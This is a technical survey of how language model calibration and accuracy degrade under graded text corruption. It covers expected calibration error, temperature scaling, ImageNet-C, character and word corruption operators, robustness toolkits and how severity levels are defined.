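# Measuring how language model calibration degrades under graded text corruption

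## Background: calibration, and the image benchmark that text suites copy

A language model that classifies a text or answers a question can also estimate the probability that it is right, called its confidence. Calibration is the agreement between confidence and accuracy. For example, a well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 0.8. Researchers mostly measure calibration on clean text, but a lot of real text isn't clean. To measure calibration on damaged text, they can use a corruption suite, which is a set of text-damaging operations (corruption operators) that a program applies to the same test items at several strengths (severity levels).

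Take a one-line film review and an operator that swaps two neighbouring letters inside a word. With no damage, then one, three and nine of the ten words hit, the review reads:

- Clean: The acting was superb and the ending moved me deeply.
- Mild: The acting was sueprb and the ending moved me deeply.
- Moderate: The actnig was sueprb and the ending mvoed me deeply.
- Heavy: Teh actnig wsa sueprb adn teh enidng mvoed me deelpy.

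The review stays positive throughout, so the corruption is label-preserving, meaning the correct answer doesn't change. Suppose a classifier gets 95% of clean reviews right and 70% of heavily damaged ones. Anyone relying on the output needs to know whether confidence falls as fast as accuracy. If average confidence also drops to about 0.70, it warns users that errors are more likely. If it stays at 0.93, users get almost no sign that the model is wrong three times in ten. A severity curve shows this difference by plotting a metric against severity level, with clean text at zero.

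### Confidence, calibration and expected calibration error

The usual definitions come from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. A classifier computes a raw score for each possible answer, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The answer with the highest probability is the prediction, and that probability is the confidence. Write $\hat{Y}$ for the prediction, $Y$ for the true answer and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence. Perfect calibration then means

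$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

A model is overconfident where its accuracy is lower than its confidence, and underconfident where its accuracy is higher. A model can be perfectly calibrated without being accurate, for example if its confidence is always 0.5 and it is right half the time.

With a finite test set nobody can check the condition at every value of $p$, so Guo and colleagues sort the answers into bins of similar confidence and compare averages within each bin. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by bin size:

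$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, and $n$ is the total number of answers. For example, suppose a model answers ten four-option questions and we use two bins. Four answers have confidences of 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5, and the other six have 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0.

| Bin | Answers | Average confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
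|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 4 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| above 0.5 | 6 | 0.90 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.28. A cruder measure, the difference between average confidence (0.70) and accuracy (0.50) over all ten answers, is only 0.20. It is smaller because the model is underconfident in the low bin, which cancels some of the overconfidence in the high one. ECE takes absolute values, which prevents cancelling between bins but drops the sign, so an ECE of 0.28 could come from too much confidence or too little. ECE also depends on where the bin edges fall, and *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) warns that the fixed-bin version can be substantially biased.

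On most of the image and document datasets that Guo and colleagues tested, ECE was between 0.04 and 0.10, and the networks tended to be overconfident. Their explanation is that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower its training loss by increasing its confidence on them.

### Temperature scaling

The remedy that worked best overall in the same paper has one adjustable number. Divide every raw score by a temperature $T$ before the softmax:

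$$\hat{q} = \max_k\, \mathrm{softmax}(z/T)_k$$

where $z$ is the list of raw scores and $\hat{q}$ the new confidence. With two possible answers scoring 2 and 0, confidence in the first is 0.88 at $T = 1$ and 0.73 at $T = 2$. A temperature above 1 softens the probabilities and one below 1 sharpens them, but the order of the answers never changes, so accuracy stays exactly where it was. The practitioner picks the $T$ that gives the lowest loss on a held-out validation set.

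Temperature scaling is simple but effective. It reduced ECE from 0.165 to 0.013 for a 110-layer image network on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, and from 0.066 to 0.018 for a sentiment classifier on film reviews. Guo and colleagues state that the method assumes validation and test data come from the same distribution, which a corruption suite deliberately violates.

### ImageNet-C

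Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) set the template for text corruption suites in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They took the validation images of ImageNet, a standard test in which a program assigns photographs to 1,000 classes, and damaged them with 15 types of corruption from four families: noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts. Each type has five severity levels, from barely visible to ruinous, which gives 75 damaged versions of each image. Where possible, they also varied the damage within a level, so the fog, for example, differs from image to image.

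To score a classifier $f$ on corruption $c$, they add up its error rates $E$ over the five levels and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network that serves as a yardstick:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}}$$

Each network's error is divided by AlexNet's because some corruptions are harder than others. AlexNet's error averages 88.6% under Gaussian noise and 56.5% under changes of brightness. ResNet-50, a much stronger network, scores 80 and 57 on those two (as percentages of AlexNet's error), so its actual error rates are roughly 71% and 32%. Its average score over all 15 corruption types is 76.7, well below AlexNet's 100. The relative measure subtracts each network's error on clean images before dividing, which is 23.9% for ResNet-50 and 43.5% for AlexNet. ResNet-50 scores 105 on this measure, slightly worse than AlexNet,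 which suggests that it makes fewer mistakes on corrupted images mainly because it makes fewer mistakes on all images.

Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied four more corruptions for validation (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation), one for each family, and asked researchers not to train on the 15 test corruptions. If developers tune a model on those 15, its score overstates how well it handles unseen corruptions. Anyone building a text suite can take the same precaution.

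That only helps with deliberate tuning. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that models trained on images scraped from the web have already seen most of the ImageNet-C corruptions, since blur and compression artefacts are common online, and that scores on the benchmark are levelling off as a result. Their replacement uses stranger distortions but keeps the five levels. Web text is also full of typos, so a text suite made of common ones probably has the same weakness.

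### From accuracy to calibration

ImageNet-C scores measure only errors, not confidence. Hendrycks and Dietterich deliberately left predicted probabilities out of a companion benchmark of slightly altered images because models differ in calibration. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, published later the same year, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) measured those differences.

They trained image classifiers on clean data, ran them on 16 types of corruption at five intensities each, and plotted accuracy and ECE at every intensity. They tested several ways of producing a confidence on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a ten-class set of small pictures. The methods included the plain softmax probability, temperature scaling, dropout (switch off random parts of the network, predict many times and average) and ensembles (train ten networks separately and average their probabilities). The quartiles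 below pool all corruption types and intensities, so the 75th percentile represents conditions where a method did badly, whatever their nominal intensity.

| Method | CIFAR-10 ECE: 25th | 50th | 75th percentile | ImageNet ECE: 25th | 50th | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
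| Dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

For every method, both accuracy and calibration got worse as the damage increased. Good calibration on clean images did not predict good calibration on damaged ones. The clearest example is temperature scaling, which on CIFAR-10 beats the ensemble at the 25th percentile but does much worse than it at the 75th.

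The finding about temperature scaling has held up rather well. On satellite images with cloud of severity 3, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that a temperature fitted on clean data barely changed ECE, which was 0.403 with it and 0.400 without. *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* (Salvador, Voleti and colleagues, 2021) had some success fitting the temperature on deliberately corrupted images instead. The advantage of ensembles looks less secure. For one of the satellite models, an ensemble lowered ECE by 0.026 at severity 3 but raised it by 0.027 at severity 5, and *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) notes contradictory evidence on whether ensembles are better calibrated than their own members.

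Whether ECE rises with corruption severity depends on the generation of model. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested older and newer networks on 19 ImageNet-C corruptions. In the older networks, ECE rose with severity, as expected. The newer ones (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) were underconfident on clean images, and their ECE fell as the images got worse. Corruption raised confidence relative to accuracy in both groups, but in the newer models this increase first offset the initial underconfidence. A falling ECE curve can therefore result from two errors cancelling, which is visible only in the signed gap between confidence and accuracy. Recalibrating on clean images removes the initial underconfidence, so it no longer offsets the effect of corruption. For EVA, temperature scaling made ECE worse than no correction, by 0.018 at severity level 4 and 0.034 at level 5.

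Ovadia and colleagues included a text experiment, but it did not corrupt the text by degrees. They trained a small network on ten newsgroup topics and tested it on posts from ten others, so none of its possible answers was correct. Their advertising experiment, in which models predicted clicks from tables of categories, was closer to a text suite. They replaced each category with a random new token at a fixed probability, which set the severity. In that experiment, temperature scaling made calibration worse, with a median ECE of 0.113 against 0.097 for the uncorrected model.

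Studies of text models long tested calibration by switching datasets rather than adding graded noise. Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, trained the language model RoBERTa to choose the likeliest continuation of a sentence. Its ECE was 0.018 on familiar material and 0.119 on a harder set built to mislead such models, and a temperature fitted on the familiar set lowered the second figure only to 0.112. This agrees with the image results, but two test sets give only two points rather than a curve of ECE against shift level. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) plots that curve for corrupted images, but still tests the language model Llama3-8B by switching from one set of questions to others.

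### What does not carry over to text

An image is a grid of numbers, so a program can add a little or a lot of noise to every pixel. *PerturbScore* (2023) points out that with text, continuous noise can go only into the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the text inside a model. An operator either swaps two letters or leaves them alone. A text suite can instead vary how many letters or words it alters, but at low levels the damage depends on which words happen to be hit. In the mild version of the film review, the single swap landed on "superb", which conveys much of the verdict, whereas a swap in "the" would hardly have mattered.

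Adding snow to a photograph of a frog doesn't change the correct label unless the snow hides the frog, but changing one letter of a text can, as when "the film is not good" becomes "the film is now good". The survey *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) suggests this isn't rare. It reports evidence that a significant share of altered texts lose their original label or divide the people asked to judge them. If the benchmark keeps the original label, a model that reads the new sentence correctly and confidently is marked wrong, and the ECE counts its justified confidence as overconfidence.

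The last difference is tokenization. Before a language model processes a text, a tokenizer cuts it into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, usually keeping common words whole and splitting rare ones, and misspelt words are nearly always rare. In *TokSuite* (2025), one tokenizer has a single piece for "doctor" but splits "doctro" into "doc" and "tro". Li, Liu and Gao (2023), in *Can Pretrained Language Models Derive Correct Semantics from Corrupt Subwords under Noise?*, tested one-edit typos in sentiment adjectives and found that, for three models of the BERT family, between 50% and 58% of the misspelt words kept none of their original pieces. They also misspelt words whose sentiment BERT had classified correctly. BERT still got 56% right when a single-piece word lost its piece, compared with 80% when some of the original pieces survived. These words were tested in isolation, though, and a sentence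 gives a model more context.

Typos may hurt a model because the letters are wrong, or only because the word is split into more pieces. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) found that models generally do better on inputs in which no word is split, but split words also tend to be rarer, so that comparison doesn't show whether splitting itself does the harm. A cleaner test splits a correctly spelt word artificially. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) builds such controls, matching "you / neg" (from "youneg") with "y / oung", which has the same number of pieces and no typo. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) ran a similar comparison inside Llama2-7B, checking whether the model's internal state at a word's last piece pointed to the intact word. At the best layer, it did so for more than 80% of words that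 were merely split and about 40% of words with a typo. So the model repairs much of the splitting by itself, and the wrong letters do further harm.

The amount of fragmentation a model must repair depends on its tokenizer. *TokSuite* reports that tokenizers which keep whole words as single pieces tend to be more vulnerable to noise, while those that use smaller units split clean and corrupted text more consistently. The same corruption at the same severity level can therefore fragment one model's input much more than another's.

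## The operations that corrupt text, and the toolkits that supply them

Applying an operator takes two random draws, one for the place in the text and one for the change to make there. The table shows twelve common operators, each applied once to the film review from the previous section.

| Operator | What the program draws | The review afterwards | What it imitates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent swap | a word, then two neighbouring letters | The acting was sueprb and the ending moved me deeply. | fingers striking in the wrong order |
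| Keyboard neighbour | a letter, then a key beside it | The acting was supwrb and the ending moved me deeply. | a finger landing on the wrong key |
| Insertion | a position, then any letter | The acting was supegrb and the ending moved me deeply. | a stray keystroke |
| Deletion | a letter | The acting was supeb and the ending moved me deeply. | a missed key |
| Random replacement | a letter, then any other letter | The acting was supkrb and the ending moved me deeply. | typing errors in general |
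| Visual confusion | a letter, then a look-alike | The acting was 5uperb and the ending moved me deeply. | scanning errors, or deliberate disguise |
| Word deletion | a word | The acting was and the ending moved me deeply. | a word left out in haste |
| Word swap | two words | The ending was superb and the acting moved me deeply. | loose word order |
| Synonym replacement | a word, then a thesaurus entry | The acting was brilliant and the ending moved me deeply. | another writer's vocabulary |
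| Case change | a word | The acting was SUPERB and the ending moved me deeply. | emphasis, or a stuck caps lock |
| Punctuation | a gap between words, then a mark | The acting was superb ; and the ending moved me deeply. | careless punctuation |
| Spacing | a space to remove, or a place to add one | The actingwas superb and the ending moved me deeply. | a missed or extra press of the space bar |

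### Character operators

The names in the table don't refer to the same operation in every source. Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, swap a letter with its left or right neighbour. In *Aspects*, the documentation of WildNLP, a Python toolkit from 2019, a swap can exchange any two characters of a word, even identical ones such as the t's in "letter", which leaves the word unchanged. Moradi and Samwald use "replacement" for substituting a character from a neighbouring key, whereas Qiu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Multimodal Image-Text Models under Distribution Shift*, use it for substituting any random character and list keyboard slips separately.

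Operators also differ in which letters they can change. Moradi and Samwald never delete the first or last letter of a word or insert one at either end. People can still read a word whose inner letters are scrambled if its first and last letters stay in place. *From Hero to Zéroe* (Eger and Benz, 2020) uses this ability as the basis for an operator that shuffles only the inner letters, which might turn "superb" into "seprub". A harsher version shuffles every letter ("brepus"), and it lowered the accuracy of the language model RoBERTa more than the inner shuffle did.

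Random character edits sometimes produce real words. In Qiu and colleagues' example caption about a metal strainer filled with apples, random insertion turns "An" into "And" and random replacement turns "filled" into "fillet". A nonsense word like "supkrb" usually breaks into several tokens, which makes the input look unusual. "Fillet" is more likely to stay whole or split in a familiar way, so the model gets an ordinary word with the wrong meaning, and its confidence may well stay high.

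Visual confusion covers two different operators. The mild one imitates errors made by optical character recognition (OCR), the software that turns scanned pages into text, using a fixed list of common mistakes such as "0range" for "orange" and "app1es" for "apples". The severe one comes from Eger and Benz, who drew each of about 65,000 Unicode characters as a picture of 24 by 24 pixels and trained a network to compress each picture into 256 numbers. The operator replaces a letter with one of the 20 characters whose numbers are closest to its own. This produces accented, barred and foreign letters that most people can still read.

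These attacks cut RoBERTa's score on natural language inference by more than 40% when applied to only a fifth of the words. In this task, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Eger and Benz attribute the drop partly to tokenization. The tokenizer splits words with strange characters into many more pieces, so a long input can exceed the model's length limit and lose its ending.

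The Zéroe benchmark has several more character operators. One strips the vowels, as in text messages, so "superb" becomes "sprb". Another cuts off the last letter, leaving "super", which has a similar meaning. A third inserts symbols inside words ("su:pe:rb"), a common trick for getting past online moderation. The phonetic operator uses one network to convert spelling into sounds and another to convert the sounds back, and keeps the result only if it sounds like the original. It did the least harm, at most 10 points at the highest strength, but many of its outputs were identical to the input.

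### Word operators

Word deletion is the simplest operator to define, but its effect is one of the least predictable because it depends heavily on which word is removed. Qiu and colleagues give every word the same probability of removal. *Benchmarking Popular Classification Models' Robustness to Random and Targeted Corruptions* (Desai, Tamilselvam and colleagues, 2020) exempts very common words such as "the" and "is", so each deletion removes more information.

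To corrupt word order, Qiu and colleagues swap two words from anywhere in the sentence, and Moradi and Samwald shuffle a run of consecutive words. The swapped review in the table is still fluent and positive, but it now says the acting moved the reviewer. A sentiment classifier should give the same answer, but the correct answer to "What moved the reviewer?" has changed, so whether the operator preserves the label depends on the task.

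Shuffling the words in a text hurts some models more than others. Moradi and Samwald tested four models on sorting questions by the kind of answer they call for. Shuffling lowered the score of XLNet, whose training includes predicting words in many different orders, from 92.0 to 83.1. It lowered RoBERTa's score from 93.1 to 78.5 and that of the older ELMo from 84.8 to 62.9.

Synonym replacement usually looks words up in WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. Most words have several meanings, and choosing a synonym at random ignores the context. "Moved" in the film review could become "travelled", as in "the ending travelled me deeply". In Moradi and Samwald's examples, a "precious stone" becomes a "valued rock", and RoBERTa misclassifies a question about the diameter of a golf ball after it is changed to ask for the "diam" of a "golf game ball". Synonym replacement can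 also make a task easier. On short film reviews, Desai and colleagues at IBM found that the accuracy of one classifier rose by 4.8% as they replaced more words, probably because some of the synonyms expressed the sentiment more clearly. A severity curve for synonyms may therefore not slope downwards, even if the program is working correctly.

Moradi and Samwald also include negation, which turns "is known" into "is not known". Negation is useful for testing whether a model detects a change of meaning, but it changes the right answer in many tasks, so it doesn't belong in a suite that keeps the original labels.

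### Surface operators

Case, punctuation and spacing operators leave every letter and word in place. They are fairly realistic. *On the Robustness of Goal Oriented Dialogue Systems to Real-World Noise* (Krone, Sengupta and Mansour, 2021) lists unusual casing, along with misspellings and synonyms, as common in live conversations between people and bots.

The case operator of Moradi and Samwald switches the case of either the first letter or all the letters of one word. It lowered RoBERTa's score on the question-sorting task from 93.1 to 78.9, nearly as far as a letter swap did (76.7). A case-sensitive tokenizer treats "SUPERB" and "superb" as different strings and may break them into different pieces. But many systems convert all text to lower case first, so the operator has no effect on them. The IBM study removed most punctuation and converted its text to lower case, so its classifiers would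 have appeared perfectly robust to a case operator only because the preprocessing had undone the change.

Inserted punctuation does much more harm inside words than between them. Qiu and colleagues found that inserting marks between words was among the least harmful of their operators. Eger and Benz found that inserting symbols inside words was among the most harmful of theirs. At the highest strength, it lowered RoBERTa's score on part-of-speech tagging by more than 80 points. The two studies used different models and tasks, but the contrast fits how tokenizers work, since a stray mark between two words leaves both words intact.

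Spacing operators either split a word or join adjacent words. Eger and Benz lower the probability of joining with each word added to a chain, which prevents giant words. RoBERTa handled joined words fairly well, and they credit its tokenizer, which can cut "actingwas" back into familiar pieces. They did not use joining for part-of-speech labelling, because a joined word has no single correct label.

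Qiu and colleagues tested operators of all three kinds on the same models, which allows a rough ranking. One of their tasks asks whether a picture supports a sentence. For a model called TCL, accuracy on this task was 80.3% with clean text and the following with damaged text:

| Operator | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Random replacement | 64.7 |
| Keyboard neighbour | 65.3 |
| Random insertion | 65.8 |
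| Character deletion | 67.3 |
| Character swap | 67.7 |
| OCR errors | 71.8 |
| Word swap | 74.5 |
| Synonym replacement | 74.6 |
| Word deletion | 78.0 |
| Inserted punctuation | 79.8 |

Damage to letters is clearly worse here than damage to words, and Moradi and Samwald found the same general tendency in text-only models. But the ranking depends on how many letters or words each operator alters, and severity levels are not equivalent across operators.

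### Random noise and the search for the worst typo

The same operators can be applied at random or in an adversarial search. In random corruption, the program picks the place and the change without consulting the model. An adversarial search tries out changes on the model and keeps those that do the most harm, so it finds the worst typo rather than a typical one. Moradi and Samwald chose random noise because such worst cases are infrequent in practice. Eger and Benz call their operators attacks, but they also draw the positions at random. Desai and colleagues at IBM took an approach in between, using a tool called LIME to rank the words of each text by their influence on the model's answer and then damaging the most influential ones. With three words deleted from each short film review, one classifier scored 81.9% when the words were chosen at random and 70.1% when they were chosen with LIME.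 Their other classifier scored almost the same either way, 81.8% and 81.4%. Random corruption is the better basis for a severity curve because every model can be tested on the same damaged texts. Searches also distort confidence, because an attack that stops as soon as the answer flips tends to leave the model barely favoring the wrong answer, so the recorded confidence depends partly on the stopping rule.

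### The toolkits compared

Barbara Rychalska and colleagues introduced WildNLP in *Models in the Wild* (2019) and tested models for question answering, natural language inference, sentiment analysis and named entity recognition. WildNLP's package page, *Text aspects for nlp models*, lists 11 operators. Besides typos, they include wrong articles ("a" for "the"), numbers written out as words, and asterisks in negative words, which imitate how people mask profanity online.

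*TESTNAV* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) describes TextAttack (2020) as a framework for word-level adversarial changes, but uses its operators to apply a set number of edits, so TextAttack can also supply graded corruption.

Qiu and colleagues come closest to the form of ImageNet-C. They use 16 text operators, 11 of which have five severity levels each. The other five rewrite the whole sentence, for example in a formal style or by translating it into German and back, and have only one level each. This gives 60 settings in all. The six character operators come from nlpaug, a library that Edward Ma published in 2019.

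| Suite | Operators | Strength setting | Test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildNLP | 11, mainly character and surface | percentage of words, and of characters in a word | regenerated from a random seed |
| TextAttack, as Arif and colleagues use it | synonyms, typos, contractions, punctuation | one to five edits | regenerated |
| Zéroe | 10, all low-level | probability of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 | data and code public |
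| Desai and colleagues (IBM) | spelling errors, text noise, synonyms | 1, 3, 5 or 8 words | 192 fixed sets |
| Moradi and Samwald | 7 character or case, 7 word | one to four edits | regenerated, with hand-checking for three operators |
| Qiu and colleagues | 16, including whole-sentence rewriting | five levels for 11 operators, one for the rest | damaged versions of four public datasets |

Fixed test sets are safer for comparing models. With a regenerated set, two laboratories get the same damage only if they share the random seed, the settings and the version of the code. WildNLP sets a default seed of 42 for its random operators. Even fixed files don't guarantee a fair comparison. Desai and colleagues at IBM produced 96 sets for each of their two classifiers, using separate random draws, so the two classifiers were not tested on identically damaged text.

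Some suites also filter their output, which affects what is tested. Qiu and colleagues use a separate language model to compare each damaged sentence with the original. If the meanings are too far apart, they generate another damaged version, up to 100 times, and drop the sentence if none passes. This protects the labels, but it also removes the sentences that were hardest to damage without changing their meaning too much. Moradi and Samwald instead had people check the output of word deletion, negation and synonym replacement. Checking took about a minute per text, and they stopped at 200 usable items per dataset.

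These evaluations score a model's answers but ignore its confidence. They use accuracy or related measures, such as recall for image search. Zéroe does use AUROC, but only to measure how well a model separates toxic comments from harmless ones, not whether the model is more confident in its right answers than its wrong ones. The published results therefore include severity curves for accuracy but none for calibration. Adding calibration curves for a classifier takes little extra work, since the classifier already computes a probability for each answer and the researcher only has to save it.

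### No common standard

In 2019, *Models in the Wild* opened with the complaint that language processing lacked a unified approach to robustness testing. More suites have appeared since then, but none has become the standard for text that ImageNet-C is for images. The clearest evidence comes from studies that test both images and text. Qiu and colleagues took their image settings from ImageNet-C, which they described as the community's standard, but had to assemble text operators from several sources and add their own severity levels. Four years later, Arif and colleagues likewise followed the ImageNet-C scale for images but counted edits for text.

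Corruption levels are therefore not comparable across papers. "Level 3" might mean three edits in a ten-word question, three in a 200-word review, or the probability that a particular suite assigns to its third step. A steeper curve in one paper could come from a weaker model, a harsher operator or shorter texts.

Two of the larger suites are much alike but led to opposite conclusions. In *Benchmarking Robustness of Adaptation Methods on Pre-trained Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2023) built a suite with 35 text operators and 87 settings, and copied the filter from Qiu and colleagues' suite. They concluded that their models were more sensitive to damaged text than to damaged images, whereas Qiu and colleagues had concluded that theirs were more sensitive to damaged images.

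The disagreement looks smaller on NLVR2, the one reasoning dataset that both papers used, where a model judges whether a sentence is true of a pair of pictures. In Qiu and colleagues' figures, TCL lost 4.4% of its accuracy to image damage and 11.0% to text damage. Chen and colleagues' fully retrained model lost 9.7% and 12.9%, respectively. Text damage did more harm in both cases, so the papers' opposite main findings probably come largely from their choice of tasks. The sizes of the losses can't be compared between the papers, because one averages over all severity levels and the other reports only the highest, and the models and many of the operators also differ.

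A standard would have drawbacks. Developers would soon train on its operators, as they can with ImageNet-C, and researchers would learn little about other languages from one set of English typos. But with a few fixed test sets and agreed corruption levels, they could at least compare whether one model's calibration degrades faster than another's.

### Combined corruptions

All the suites above normally apply one operator at a time, though real text often has several faults at once. A hurried message, for example, may have a typo, a missing comma and no capitals. WildNLP can chain operators into a single function, in which case their order affects the result. If a typo operator first changes "superb" to "sueprb", a synonym operator won't find that word in WordNet and has to choose another.

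The obstacle is the number of combinations, since four operators with six levels each (counting zero) give $6^4 = 1{,}296$ settings, and each requires a run over the whole test set. Arif and colleagues ran all of them on 1,000 pairs of Quora questions, making up to five edits of each type: synonyms, typos, contractions ("it's" for "it is") and punctuation. They tested RoBERTa, which classified whether the two questions in each pair meant the same thing with 91.2% accuracy on clean text.

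They then looked for the settings that hurt accuracy most for a given amount of visible damage. To measure the damage, they used chrF, a score based on how many short strings of characters the old and new texts share. A setting made the list if no other setting matched it on both counts and beat it on at least one. Thirteen did:

| Operators in the setting | Settings tested | Settings on the list |
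|---|---|---|
| One | 20 | 2 |
| Two | 150 | 7 |
| Three | 500 | 2 |
| Four | 625 | 2 |

Testing operators one at a time would have missed 11 of the 13 listed settings. But settings with fewer operators were more likely to make the list. One in ten of the single-operator settings did, compared with about one in 21 of the pairs and fewer than one in 200 of the rest. For this task, testing all the singles and pairs would have found nine of the 13 with 13% of the runs. On one set of code-generation problems, by contrast, 12 of the 20 listed settings combined three operators and only five used one or two.

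TESTNAV is a search program for cases where testing every setting would take too much computation. It keeps a population of settings, recombines and mutates the best ones, and tries to find the whole list early. It had to evaluate between 36% and 89% of all settings before the list was complete. On the question pairs, a simpler genetic algorithm that merged the two goals into one score did slightly better. Arif and colleagues measured only accuracy, so their results don't show whether a typo and a missing comma together widen the gap between confidence and accuracy by more than the two do separately.

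## What a severity level measures

Papers measure the strength of a corruption operator in different units. At "severity 0.2", a program might alter 20% of the letters, alter 20% of the words, or apply 20% of a maximum strength that the researchers chose. The unit affects how quickly confidence and accuracy appear to diverge, because changing it stretches or shrinks the horizontal axis of the severity curve.

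### Four units and how to convert them

For each unit, the table gives the setting that damages about two of the ten words in the film review from the earlier sections. It also gives the effect of that setting on a longer text with a similar mix of words.

| Unit | Setting | Damaged words in a 200-word review |
|---|---|---|
| Probability per character | 5% | about 40 |
| Probability per word | 20% | about 40 |
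| Number of edits | 2 | at most 2 |
| Dial from 0 to 1 | 0.25 if the maximum is 80% of words, 1 if it is 20% | about 40 |

Converting between characters and words takes one formula. A program that alters each character with probability $p$ leaves a word of $L$ letters intact only if it spares every letter, so the chance of damage is

$$1 - (1-p)^L$$

| Probability per character | Three-letter words damaged | Five-letter words | Eight-letter words |
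|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 5% | 8% |
| 5% | 14% | 23% | 34% |
| 10% | 27% | 41% | 57% |
| 20% | 49% | 67% | 83% |

A 5% per-character corruption rate damages 23% of five-letter words ($1 - 0.95^5$) and 34% of eight-letter words. It damages long words most often, and these tend to carry the content. In the film review, "deeply" has a 26% chance of damage and "me" has a 10% chance.

Probabilities and counts also differ in how evenly they spread the damage. If each word has a 20% chance of being damaged, 11% of the copies of a ten-word text have no damaged words and 12% have four or more. A setting of two edits never damages more than two words. On short texts, the ECE at a probabilistic level therefore averages over some items that are still clean and some that are heavily damaged. On a 200-word text, the share of damaged words varies much less from copy to copy.

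The dial comes from Khomiakov and Frellsen (2026), in *Noise-Response Calibration*, who test whether a language model that labels or grades text gets worse as its input does. Their program corrupts each token with probability

$$p(\alpha) = \alpha \, p_{\max}$$

where $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1. For each token it corrupts, it picks one of several operations, including deleting the word, swapping neighbouring letters and hitting a nearby key. A dial is convenient, but $\alpha$ means nothing without $p_{\max}$. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, accuracy fell by about 42 points over the whole dial, going by the fitted line. If $p_{\max}$ were 0.2, that would be about two points for every 1% of tokens corrupted. If it were 0.8, it would be about half a point.

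Some researchers count operators instead of edits. *Robustness of LLMs to Perturbations in Text* (Singh, Singh and Vatsal, 2024) applies between one and five operators in sequence, so its level 5 has both more damage and more kinds of damage than level 1. Either difference could explain a change in a model's confidence at level 5.

### Nominal and realised rates

The nominal rate is the share of text that an operator is set to alter. The realised rate is the share it actually alters, which is usually lower.

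One reason is that operators skip many words. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) tests models that return probabilities over fixed options instead of writing text. Its typo operator alters 5%, 10% or 20% of the content words that have at least three letters. The film review has five of these (acting, superb, ending, moved and deeply), so 20% means one word, or 10% of the whole text. For the same review, 10% works out to half a word and 5% to a quarter of one. Depending on how the program rounds, each of these milder levels either leaves the review unchanged or alters one word, as the 20% level does.

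Operators that draw on a list of errors can alter only the words on that list. *Unsure but Certain* (Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran, 2027) replaced words in arithmetic problems with misspellings from a Wikipedia list of 3,212 entries. It set a rate of 60% per word, but only 15.9% of words changed. Only a little over a quarter of the words can therefore have been on the list, so even a nominal rate of 100% would change less than 30% of words.

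Some edits have no effect, such as swapping two identical letters, and others cancel out, such as swapping the "p" and "e" of "superb" twice. As the nominal rate rises, more edits land on already damaged words, so the actual share of damaged words falls further below that rate.

Caps and filters can distort the scale even more. Singh and colleagues give each operator a 30% rate but let it alter at most ten words, which is 5% of a 200-word review. They also discard any damaged text whose Jaccard similarity to the original is below 0.7. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words that two texts share, divided by the number that appear in either. If three of ten distinct words are misspelt, the texts share seven words out of 13 and the similarity is 0.54, so the filter rejects any short text that receives the nominal 30% of misspellings. Two misspellings give 0.67, so a ten-word text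 passes with at most one. Swapping the positions of whole words doesn't change the set of words, so the filter accepts any number of swaps.

Filters like this also change which items remain at each level. Heavier corruption produces more rejections, so the texts left at level 5 are those that happened to be damaged less, and the curve no longer follows the same items across levels. Researchers can avoid most of these problems by comparing each corrupted text with its original, plotting the realised corruption rate, and dropping an item from every level if the filter rejects it at any level.

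### Level 3 is not the same for every operator

In the suite by Qiu and colleagues, what the five levels measure depends on the operator. A level is a probability for word deletion, inserted punctuation and the character operators, and a number of edits for synonym replacement, word insertion and word swaps. Longer captions therefore get more typos at a given level but no more synonyms.

A shared unit wouldn't make the levels equivalent either. Inserting a comma after 10% of words is much milder than deleting 10% of them. Even ImageNet-C, with its carefully chosen levels, has this problem. *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki et al., 2026) uses ImageNet-C's corruptions to test methods of editing image models' internal representations. For the image model CLIP, Gaussian noise visibly reduced accuracy from level 3, but shot noise, which looks similar, did so only from level 4.

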